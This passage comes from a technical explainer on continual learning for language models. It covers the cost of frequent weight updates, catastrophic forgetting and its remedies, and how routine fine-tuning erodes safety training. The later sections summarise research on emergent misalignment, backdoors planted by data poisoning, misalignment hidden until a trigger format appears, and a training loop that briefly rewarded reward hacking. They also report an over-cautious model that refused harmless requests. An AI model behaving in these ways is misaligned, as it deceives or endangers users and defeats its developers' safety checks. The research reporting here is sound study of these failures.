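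Reprocessing the conversations is affordable at Cursor's pace. A model with 32 billion active parameters needs about 64 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter, ignoring attention. An eight-chip B200 server running at 30% of its rated 8-bit speed could reprocess 10,000 open sessions of 20,000 tokens each in about 20 minutes, for around $5. But all 10,000 users need this work at the same moment, so a sensible provider would switch servers over a few at a time. If the weights changed every minute, the servers would spend much of their time reprocessing old conversations.

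Draft models for speculative decoding go out of date more gradually. The main model keeps the draft's guesses up to the first one it rejects. If the draft makes four guesses and each has the same chance *a* of acceptance:

average tokens per pass = 1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴

When the main model accepts 80% of the draft model's tokens, the server produces 3.4 tokens per pass. If the main model changes and acceptance falls to 60%, the server produces 2.3 tokens per pass and needs almost 50% more passes to write the same text. The quality of the text doesn't fall, because the main model still checks every token. Baseten says that acceptance falls quickly as the main model moves away from the draft model, and that every new checkpoint needs its own matching draft model, but it gives no measurements.

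Cursor added small layers to Composer 2 that predict several tokens ahead, and trained them to reproduce the main model's own probabilities. It trained these layers together with the rest of the model during the last two stages of training on code. The method needs no human labels, so a developer could repeat it for each update with some extra computing.

Quantisation, the conversion of weights to lower precision, causes subtler problems. A conversion that worked for one checkpoint may harm the next, so Baseten tests every conversion. Cursor avoids a late conversion by using low precision during training. Its trainer runs the forward pass of the expert layers in a 4-bit format that matches the one used for inference. It uses 8 bits for the backward pass, which computes the gradients and is not needed for serving.

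The standard version of the 4-bit format applies one scaling factor to a block of data containing many tokens, so the rounding of each token depended on which others were in the batch. This made reinforcement learning diverge, so Cursor switched to a separate scaling factor for each token. Using fast approximate division in the conversion to the 4-bit format also ruined training after about a hundred steps.

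Sparse models magnify tiny errors of this kind. Kimi K2.5's router scores 384 experts and picks eight. If two experts have almost equal scores, a difference in the fifth decimal place can change which one is picked. The serving system might use expert seven for a token while the trainer, which rounds slightly differently, uses expert nine and adjusts the weights of an expert that had nothing to do with the answer. To prevent this, Cursor's serving system records which experts it used so that the trainer can use the same ones. Making the two systems agree exactly would slow them down by a factor of two or three, according to Dzhulgakov. The team accepted a slowdown of a few per cent to remove about 90% of the difference.

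### Sending a terabyte to every server

A full copy of Composer's weights is about a terabyte. Each step of simulated training takes 5 to 15 minutes and produces a new copy, which has to reach GPU clusters in the United States and Europe before it is too old to be useful. Sending the whole copy over a link that carries one gigabyte per second would take 17 minutes, longer than the step itself.

Cursor and Fireworks send only the differences between the old and new weights. One step of reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so slightly that many of the stored numbers stay exactly the same. Each part of the training system keeps a copy of what it last uploaded, compares that with the new weights and compresses the changes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts the result at "a handful of gigabytes". Dzhulgakov's spoken estimate is higher, at about a twentieth of the full model, or 50 gigabytes.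 At one gigabyte per second, sending 50 gigabytes takes under a minute.

The training machines each upload their part of the update to ordinary cloud storage in parallel, and the serving clusters download the parts in parallel too. Each cluster applies the changes to its existing copy, which makes its weights bit-for-bit identical to the trainer's. The scheme needs some bookkeeping because a cluster that misses an update can't use the next one until it catches up or loads a full copy.

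The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and a few minutes at worst. The inference servers then pause for about 30 seconds to swap the weights. Cassano says the live loop uses the same technology. In a five-hour cycle, the pause takes up less than 0.2% of serving time. With an update every five minutes, it would take up 10%, unless the provider kept spare servers to cover for those switching.

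Cursor was already delivering new weights across the Atlantic every few minutes during training, so delivery can't explain why its users waited five hours. Sending only the changed weights saves a lot of data only when updates are small. A developer who trained on billions of tokens of new text would probably change far more of the weights and have to send closer to the full terabyte, though that would hardly matter with weekly releases. Adapters are even easier to deliver, since an attention-only adapter for a model of this size fits in a fifth of a gigabyte.

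### What one update costs

By Cassano's rule of thumb, training on a token takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A forward pass is the calculation that produces a prediction. Training needs one forward pass, a second calculation of similar size to carry the error back through the layers, and a third to work out the change to each weight.

Cursor does not publish the cost of an update, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume five billion tokens per update, 32 billion active parameters, and eight-chip B200 servers that achieve 30% of their rated 8-bit speed and cost $16 an hour:

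one forward pass: 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion operations per token

training: 3 × 64 billion × 5 billion tokens = 9.6 × 10²⁰ operations

time: 9.6 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.08 × 10¹⁶ per second ≈ 25 server-hours

cost: 25 × $16 = $400

An update costs between half and three times as much as serving the five billion tokens it learns from, depending on whether the model read or wrote them. Reading takes one forward pass at high efficiency, so if all five billion were users' code and documents, serving them would have cost about $130, a third of the cost of training. If the model wrote them all, serving would have cost $780, at the $0.156 per million output tokens that Shan and colleagues calculated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Customers would have paid far more than the cost of either training or serving. At Composer 2.5's list price of $0.50 per million input tokens, reading five billion tokens brings in $2,500.

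The estimate leaves out attention, which takes up a growing share of the arithmetic as sessions get longer. Including it might double or triple the $400. The estimate also assumes the GPUs are always working. If Cursor reserved 25 servers for the full five hours and used them for only one, the cost would rise to $2,000 per update, or about $3.5 million a year. It could recover some of that by using the idle GPUs for other work. While training Composer 2, Cursor did the reverse and borrowed GPUs from its live service when few people were using it.

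A company that SpaceX bought for $60 billion could easily afford these sums. Engineers, failed experiments and evaluation runs surely cost more than computing the new weights. For a shared model with heavy traffic, the cost of that computation doesn't prevent daily updates.

### Training many adapters at once

For personal versions, by contrast, loading the model can take longer than training it. Suppose someone exchanges 20,000 tokens a day with an assistant the size of Composer, and a nightly run expands them twentyfold into practice dialogues, as Dennis and colleagues did. Training an adapter takes only about two forward passes' worth of arithmetic per token, because the base model's weights don't change. The B200 server would finish the night's 400,000 tokens in about five seconds, but loading a terabyte of base weights from storage at 10 gigabytes per second would take 100 seconds.

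A provider that started a new job for each user would spend 95% of its server time loading the same base model. With a million users, those jobs would occupy about 1,200 servers around the clock and cost about $14 per user per month. If the base model stayed loaded and only the adapters changed, 60 servers could do the same work for about 70 cents per user per month.

Trajectory's method, "Continuous Multi-LoRA Training", treats training as a service that is always running, according to a repost on the site gmagazine. Usually, a team reserves GPUs, loads a model, runs one job and releases the hardware. The repost divides modern reinforcement learning into three parts: a sampler that generates sessions with the current weights, a trainer that computes the update, and a synchronisation step that sends the new weights back to the sampler. In a continual-learning product, these parts have to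 stay ready because customers' live interactions become training inputs.

Many adapters can be trained together, much as they are served together. The frozen base model can process examples from many customers in one batch, while each customer's A and B matrices receive gradients only from that customer's data. Training also requires a few extra numbers for every adapter weight, mainly running averages of recent gradients, so an adapter can take up several times as much memory in training as in service. For an attention-only adapter, the total is still about a gigabyte, which the provider can move to disk between nightly training runs.

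## Why does new learning overwrite old, and how far can this be prevented?

A network keeps many abilities in the same weights, and ordinary training adjusts those weights to fit the new data alone. Three weights, *a*, *s* and *b*, are enough to show the problem. Suppose a network answers an old task with *a* + *s* and a new task with *s* + *b*, so the two tasks share *s*. The right answers are 1 and 1.5. Training on the old task has left *a* and *s* at 0.5 and *b* at 0:

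old task: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 (correct)

new task: 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 (too low by 1)

The developer now trains on the new task alone. Raising *s* reduces the error exactly as much as raising *b*, so training raises both by 0.5:

new task: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 (correct)

old task: 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 (too high by 0.5)

The network has forgotten the old task, although it had the capacity to do both. It could have left *s* at 0.5 and raised *b* to 1, but nothing in the new data favoured that solution. If the developer had mixed in examples of the old task, training would have moved *a* to 0.17, *s* to 0.83 and *b* to 0.67, which gives the right answers on both tasks.

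Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, and researchers still call it "catastrophic."

A network can also forget because it has no spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on a mix of English and Spanish and then on Spanish alone, with a penalty for changing their existing behavior. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

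### How researchers measure forgetting

The usual experiment trains a model on several tasks in sequence and tests it on all of them after each stage. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, use a standard formula:

forgetting = average over all tasks of (accuracy at the end − best accuracy reached on that task)

Suppose a model's accuracy peaks at 90% on the first task and ends at 80%, peaks at 70% on the second and ends at 64%, and reaches 60% on the third. The changes are −10, −6 and 0 points, so forgetting, which is their average, is −5.3 points. The last task always contributes zero because no training follows it, so the average slightly understates forgetting in short sequences.

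This formula covers only the tasks in the sequence. To measure the effect on other abilities, researchers run general benchmarks before and after training, and whether they detect forgetting depends on which benchmarks they choose. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on legal data. Its scores rose slightly on factual knowledge and instruction-following, the two most common kinds of benchmark, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

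Benchmarks can also exaggerate the damage. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), apparent losses on one reasoning test came mainly from answers that weren't on a line the scoring program could read. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "spurious forgetting", in which a model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task, and a little more training restores performance. An earlier study listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that fine-tuning skews a model's guess about which task it faces rather than erasing the ability. Users get the wrong answer whether the knowledge is lost or just not applied, but the second problem costs much less to fix.

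### Replaying old data

Replay means mixing examples of old material into the new training data, as in the three-weight network. Adding one old example for every new one doubles the cost of training. For the five-billion-token Composer update estimated earlier, that would add $400, a small sum for a shared model. In *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, Hickok (2025) cut the number of replayed examples by up to 55% without losing performance. The method replays few old examples while the model learns the new task, then adds a short phase of training on old material only. Hickok's experiments used image classifiers, so the saving may differ for language models.

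How much replay helps depends on the new data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that material unlike the original training set, such as mathematics, caused more forgetting than material like Wikipedia, and that replay helped more when the new material was unfamiliar.

Frontier developers have their original training data, but a company that fine-tunes another developer's open model usually does not. Marek and colleagues replaced the missing data with text generated by the model itself. They gave Llama 3.2 1B only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its training data, including a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated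 text. The penalty almost eliminated the performance losses on three tests of science and general knowledge.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also tried self-generated examples but found them too similar to one another to make much difference. They used public web text instead, which worked well. But when Marek and colleagues trained Llama to predict substitute text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than it did without replay, perhaps because the substitute text was also new to the model.

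### Penalising change

A KL penalty discourages the model from changing its answers. KL divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's:

KL = sum over possible outputs of new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

If the coding assistant goes from using os.path in 80% of cases and pathlib in 20% to 30% and 70%, the KL divergence is 0.58. If it goes to 5% and 95%, the figure is 1.34. The developer adds this quantity to the training objective:

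loss = error on the new data + β × KL(new model, old model)

In reinforcement learning, the model instead maximises its reward minus β × KL. A larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour but leaves it less free to learn.

Riemer and colleagues tested this penalty and replay on four Qwen2.5 models, using LoRA adapters and only 1,000 examples of tasks such as writing headlines. The table shows results averaged over all models and tasks. General ability is the mean score on six benchmarks.

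| Method | General ability lost (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Replay, one old example per new one | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay and KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The strongest penalty prevents forgetting largely by stopping the model from learning the new task. Replay with a weak penalty is more useful because it keeps the full gain on the new task and avoids about four-fifths of the forgetting.

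The penalty requires one extra forward pass, through the old model. Riemer and colleagues put the added computation at 50% for full fine-tuning. By Cassano's rule that training takes as much computation as three forward passes, the extra pass would add a third, or about $130 for the Composer update. The old model also has to stay in memory, which takes another terabyte for a model of that size. With an adapter, the frozen base model is already in memory, so the extra memory is negligible.

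A weight penalty works on the weights instead of the answers. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from 2017, which gives every weight an importance score for the old tasks:

loss = error on the new data + λ × sum over weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

In the three-weight network, any such penalty on *s* would make training change only *b*. For a large model, the developer has to store an old value and an importance score for every weight, which takes about four terabytes for Composer at 16 bits per number. Calculating the scores also takes extra backward passes over data from the old tasks. The extra storage and computation have made EWC awkward to use on models that already fill many servers.

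### Changing fewer weights, or changing them at different speeds

An adapter can cause forgetting even though it contains few weights, because it affects every answer the model gives. The adapters that lost 15.4 points in the table above had less than half a per cent as many weights as the models they modified. Biderman and colleagues found that adapters usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but in one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, LoRA both learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

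The sparse memory layers described earlier have a better record, although Lin and colleagues tested them only on factual questions. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, updating these layers caused little forgetting, while full fine-tuning on the same material taught the model little and severely damaged its performance on school maths.

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a "continuum memory system" in which some parts of the network update often and others rarely, so memories last for different lengths of time. A single user's odd request might alter only the fast-updating weights, which later requests soon overwrite, while a pattern that recurs for weeks would reach the slow-updating ones. Updating the slow weights less often reduces the chances of damaging them. But a lasting lesson must eventually enter those weights, where it can still interfere with older knowledge. The developer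 also has to choose how often each part updates.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training method may matter as much as any added protection against forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They repeated the training with dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths.

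The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to what the model already does. The test used a small image network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The network could answer with any even digit for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose it sees a 4 and answers "4" with 60% probability, "2" with 20% and "3" with 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "2" equally, so it removes "3" and keeps the other two in the same ratio, at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the old network is 0.22. Supervised training might instead label every even digit "2". The network would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be 1.61, about seven times as large.

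In that network, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the team used. For language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small network. When the team chose supervised labels that kept the network as close as possible to its old behavior, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore comes from the data, and a developer could get much of it by fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers.

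Lai and colleagues tested a longer sequence by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, on seven sets of visual questions one after another. Their main reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question.

| Method | Average accuracy at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.5% | – |
| Supervised, one task after another | 54.0% | −10.4 |
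| GRPO, one task after another | 60.0% | −2.3 |
| Supervised, all tasks together | 62.9% | – |

Accuracy on the first task, a set of science questions, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with supervised training and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. In a shorter test on a smaller model, GRPO also caused less forgetting than supervised training with replay.

Part of this gap may come from the learning rate, which was ten times as high in the supervised runs as in the GRPO runs. Marek and colleagues show that a lower rate reduces forgetting by itself. GRPO also learned some tasks less well, reaching 41.3% on questions about pathology images, compared with 62.2% for supervised training. The comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues is cleaner because they varied the settings for both methods.

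Lai and colleagues disagree about the cause, too. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO hardly changed the final accuracy, although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. They point to the way GRPO calculates an update. If all the attempts at a question succeed or all fail, none is better than the average and the weights don't change, whereas supervised training changes them every time. The result of removing the penalty doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, whose models stayed close to the original without an explicit penalty.

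*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) fits this account less well. The study examined attention heads, the components that relate one token to another, in Qwen2.5 3B and identified 297 that the model relied on to answer chemistry questions. After supervised training on science questions, about 52% of those heads were still in use, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. This suggests that a model can change its answers considerably while keeping the internal mechanisms that produce them. The evidence is thin because the study tested only one model and started reinforcement learning from the supervised version, so the second stage may have repaired damage done by the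 first.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes. If a library renames a function and the model never writes the new name, no attempt earns a reward and the model does not learn the change. Keeping a model's knowledge current therefore needs supervised examples or something similar.

One compromise is to show the model an expert's solution only when all eight of its own attempts fail, as Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do in *TSRL*. They took a 7-billion-parameter agent that had learned to shop on a simulated website and taught it household tasks. Supervised training cut its success rate at shopping from 64.3% to 29.4%. Reinforcement learning alone left it at 65.0%, while the combined method raised it to 68.3% and did best on the household tasks.

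### Harder tests

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the earlier experiments were too easy. The datasets that Lai and colleagues used were two to seven years older than the model, so its original training may have included similar material. Luo and colleagues chose five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medicine, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them in sequence. GSPO is a newer method related to GRPO, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method.

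| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised training, so the earlier finding holds, but more weakly. But a loss of 14 points over five tasks is far too much for a product. GSPO also reduced the model's average on eleven outside benchmarks from 59.5% to 50.9%.

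Their diagnosis is that developers measure KL divergence on the wrong data. The usual penalty compares the old and new models on the task now being learned. A coding assistant could stay close to its old answers about file paths while its answers about tax law drift, and the penalty would not register it. Divergence on the old tasks is what limits forgetting, and Luo and colleagues prove a bound:

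largest possible loss = reward range × √(response length ÷ 2 × average KL per token on the old task)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 per token allows a loss of up to 22 percentage points. The actual loss may be far smaller, which is how the model in the attention-head study could have a large divergence and still forget little.

CPO does not need old data. After each task, it finds the weights that moved most in each matrix, adds them to a protected list, and penalises further changes to them. Large movement is a rough sign that a weight matters to the task, and recording it adds almost no overhead. Accuracy depends on both the choice of weights and the form of the penalty. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. Protecting the weights that moved most, but penalising the square of each change as EWC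 does, gave 57.4%, because a squared penalty is weak for small changes, and many of them add up. CPO penalises the absolute size of each change, which keeps most of the protected weights close to their old values.

A frontier developer is in a better position than this method assumes, because it usually has its old training prompts and can measure the divergence on them directly, as the replay method of Marek and colleagues does. Their results and the argument of Luo and colleagues both suggest keeping the model's answers stable on old material while letting them change on new material.

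Self-distillation, which did best in the CLaaS experiment and which Cursor used in training Composer 2.5, lost earlier skills in a harder test. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the maths stage, self-distillation scored 56.4% on a competition test, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its maths score had dropped to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before the first stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

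In self-distillation, the student learns from the teacher on every token. If the teacher has a habit of pointless self-checking or odd formatting, the student copies it thousands of times. When the teacher is a regularly updated copy of the student, the habit passes back to the teacher. In one version with a fast-changing teacher, scores fell to near zero after the third stage. Updating the teacher only occasionally and freezing it in between repaired much of the damage within a single subject. Cursor uses the method to correct individual mistakes with a short hint, which is closer to the conditions in which Wang and colleagues found it reliable.

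### What happens in large models?

Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models report forgetting as well, in the successive stages of their own training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes "cumulative degradation" as one stage of reinforcement learning follows another. Its developers repair it in a final stage, with checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. The current model answers a prompt from an earlier stage, and the training system compares the two models' probabilities for each token:

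push on a token = ln(earlier checkpoint's probability ÷ current model's probability)

If the earlier checkpoint gives a token a 60% probability and the current model gives it 20%, training pushes the token's probability up with a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1. The weight is zero where the two models agree. One attempt per prompt is enough, but the developer has to keep the old checkpoints running to supply the probabilities.

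This kind of repair is becoming common. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) orders its training stages to limit forgetting, then uses a similar method to recover what was lost. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 combines separately trained specialists in this way. So forgetting occurs at frontier scale, and developers can undo enough of it to ship a model, but they do this only a few times per release and have time to check the result.

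Whether larger models forget more is unsettled. In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, they clearly did:

| Model size | Points lost, ordinary fine-tuning | Points lost, KL penalty with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 17.1 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Hou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forgetting also increased with model size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. But in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot far less than one with half a billion. Marek and colleagues also found that larger models forget less when the models start out equally good at predicting text. Thede and colleagues tested seven models from 4 to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting.

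Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. Riemer and colleagues chose their learning rate in trials on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size. Larger models often need a lower rate, so the updates to the 14-billion-parameter model may have been too strong. The trend also largely disappears with the KL penalty, which suggests that the training method matters more than model size.

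There is some reason to think frontier models have enough spare capacity to learn more without forgetting. DeepSeek V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 22 for each of its 671 billion parameters. That is close to the 20 tokens per parameter at which Marek and colleagues' small model could learn without forgetting, and far below 17,000. Lack of capacity is therefore probably not the main obstacle, although nobody has shown that the comparison holds for a mixture-of-experts model a hundred thousand times larger.

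### Hundreds of updates in a row

The longest sequences of language-model training described above have seven stages. A model that changes daily would go through 365 in a year, and one on Cursor's five-hour cycle would go through 1,752. Small losses compound. If each update preserved a fixed share of the model's other abilities, this much would remain after a year:

| Retention per update | Weekly updates | Daily updates | Five-hourly updates |
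|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 59% | 3% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 96% | 84% |

The real decline should be slower, because one update can restore what another damaged, and a few hours of feedback change a model much less than training on a new subject does. Still, a loss of 0.1% per update, too small to notice in a single comparison, would compound to about 30% over a year of daily releases.

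Hickok provides some direct evidence on long sequences of training batches, though only for image classifiers. Training on 120 categories in up to 60 small batches gave worse results than training on the same categories in a few large ones. This is a problem for live reinforcement learning, where a developer who updates less often to limit forgetting has to learn from staler data.

The remedies may also become less effective over many updates. A KL penalty that compares each version with the previous one allows a little drift every time, and the drift adds up. A penalty that always compares with the original release eventually blocks new learning. CPO protects more weights with every task, so if each update added a different 1% of the weights, all of them would be protected after a hundred updates. Self-written replay also degrades, because by the three-hundredth update the model is imitating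 text from a version that has itself drifted.

The simplest defence is to return to a clean checkpoint every month or quarter and train it once on everything collected since, so that updates don't build on one another indefinitely. At $400 per five-hour update, reprocessing a month of Composer's data would cost about $58,000. This works well for documents and corrected answers, but less well for accept-or-reject feedback, because that feedback is about answers from versions no longer in service. The developer would have to recreate the gains from it by distillation or in simulation.

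Retraining from scratch is cheapest for personal adapters. At the rates estimated earlier, retraining one user's adapter on a full year of conversations would take an eight-chip server about half an hour and cost $8. But the provider would have to keep all those conversations, which some customers will not allow.

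## Can routine updates weaken a model's safety training?

Yes, routine updates can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, so a later update can overwrite this training just as it can overwrite the model's school maths. In small models, three updates on harmless data undid much of the safety training. Several defences work well in experiments, but the longest test described below covers only five updates, and some defences also make the model refuse harmless requests.

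### Why refusals are easy to lose

Some safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests, are separate from the model, so updating its weights doesn't change them. Refusals come from the model itself, which learns them during fine-tuning. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reviews evidence that this training changes little in the model, mainly teaching it to open its response with a refusal phrase. One study it cites found that refusal depended on a single pattern in a model's internal activity, while later work found several.

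Nearly every example in a coding assistant's feedback shows it doing what the user asked. Training on those examples could make it slightly more likely to begin any response by complying, even when it should refuse. Suppose it refuses 98% of dangerous requests (odds of 49 to 1) and each update halves those odds. After one update it would still refuse 96%, so a developer who tested it then would see almost nothing wrong, but it would refuse only 86% after three updates and 60% after five.

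### Harmless data, harmful result

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) provides early evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, both now old, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 requests that the developers' own policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). After one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses received the worst rating, compared with 1.8% for the original model. The two tests used different system prompts, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large. High learning rates and small batches generally made the damage worse, and refusals about malware and fraud weakened more than most.

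Repeated updates can weaken a model's safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on code, German news summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples of each. Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of 240 harmful requests before the updates and 33.5% on average afterwards. Mistral-7B, which had weak safeguards to begin with, went from 52.1% to 68.7%.

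The effect of an update depended on what came before it. The science questions raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but Llama finished at 47.7% on average when they came last. So a developer can't approve a dataset once and assume it will be safe to use on every later version. Three rounds of code alone raised Llama's rate by 22.9 points, so the increase didn't require varied data.

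Ordinary product metrics might even improve as safety training weakens. Before the three updates, Llama-3-8B was overcautious and refused 72% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Afterward it refused 12%. Users would welcome that change, so training on their satisfaction would create no pressure to reverse it.

Guo and colleagues ran a longer sequence of updates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, covering medicine, law, code, finance and science. Their safety score, an average of refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 after three updates and to 24.9 after five. The model's score on a general knowledge test dropped by only 1.3 points over the first three updates.

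Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that good behaviour before an update, however thorough the tests, cannot guarantee good behaviour after it. They built their fragile models deliberately, though, and do not claim that ordinary training often produces them.

### When a narrow lesson changes the whole model

Training can weaken a model's refusals, making it more willing to help with bad requests. It can also make the model give harmful answers to innocent questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in early 2025 and describe it further in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

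Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as offering malicious advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After the same fine-tuning, the more capable GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

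Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers. On this explanation, a model that secretly gives its user bad code is acting like a malicious assistant, and training strengthens that whole character. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites another explanation, that becoming generally harmful takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming harmful about one subject only.

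The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals would miss the problem. Researchers have since produced the same kind of misalignment in many model families and sizes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the causes include incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even data that looks harmless. Training on examples of reward hacking can also cause it, so a live training loop that briefly rewards cheating, as Cursor's did, could cause misalignment beyond the cheating itself.

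In a real product, bad examples would be a small minority of the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the good examples can hide the resulting misalignment without removing it. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were good answers to ordinary questions, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When asked the same questions but told to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some of the effect remained with only 5% insecure code. Training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations didn't reliably remove the effect.

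These experiments are harsher than ordinary use because all the bad examples in a set showed the same kind of bad behavior, and most were synthetic. Programmers who accept flawed code make many unrelated mistakes, along with far more good decisions. It is not known whether training on such scattered errors would give a model a bad character.

### Learning from strangers

A developer chooses the training data for an ordinary release. When a model learns from use, part of that data comes from its users and from the people who wrote the web pages, emails and code libraries it reads for them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel asks how a developer who pools lessons from many users would stop some of them from planting a malicious inclination in the shared model.

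Deliberately adding harmful training data is called poisoning. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they don't include the trigger. Qi and colleagues built a backdoored model that gave the worst kind of response to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

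Two recent results make safety screening of training data look less reliable. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can become effective once a developer mixes them with clean ones.

Accept-or-reject feedback gives an attacker less room than text does, since each accept or reject carries at most one bit. A coordinated group could still reward a bad habit, but it would have to outvote everyone else. Researchers prepared the data in all the experiments above, so the results show that poisoning can work, but not how easily an outsider could do it to a live product.

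### Mixing in safety data

The simplest defence is to include examples of safe behaviour in every update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to each round of 5,000. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. They used the examples in two ways. One was ordinary training on the supplied answers, and the other trained the model to match the original model's token scores on those examples. The table gives averages over three of the six orders, and the harmless requests superficially resemble dangerous ones.

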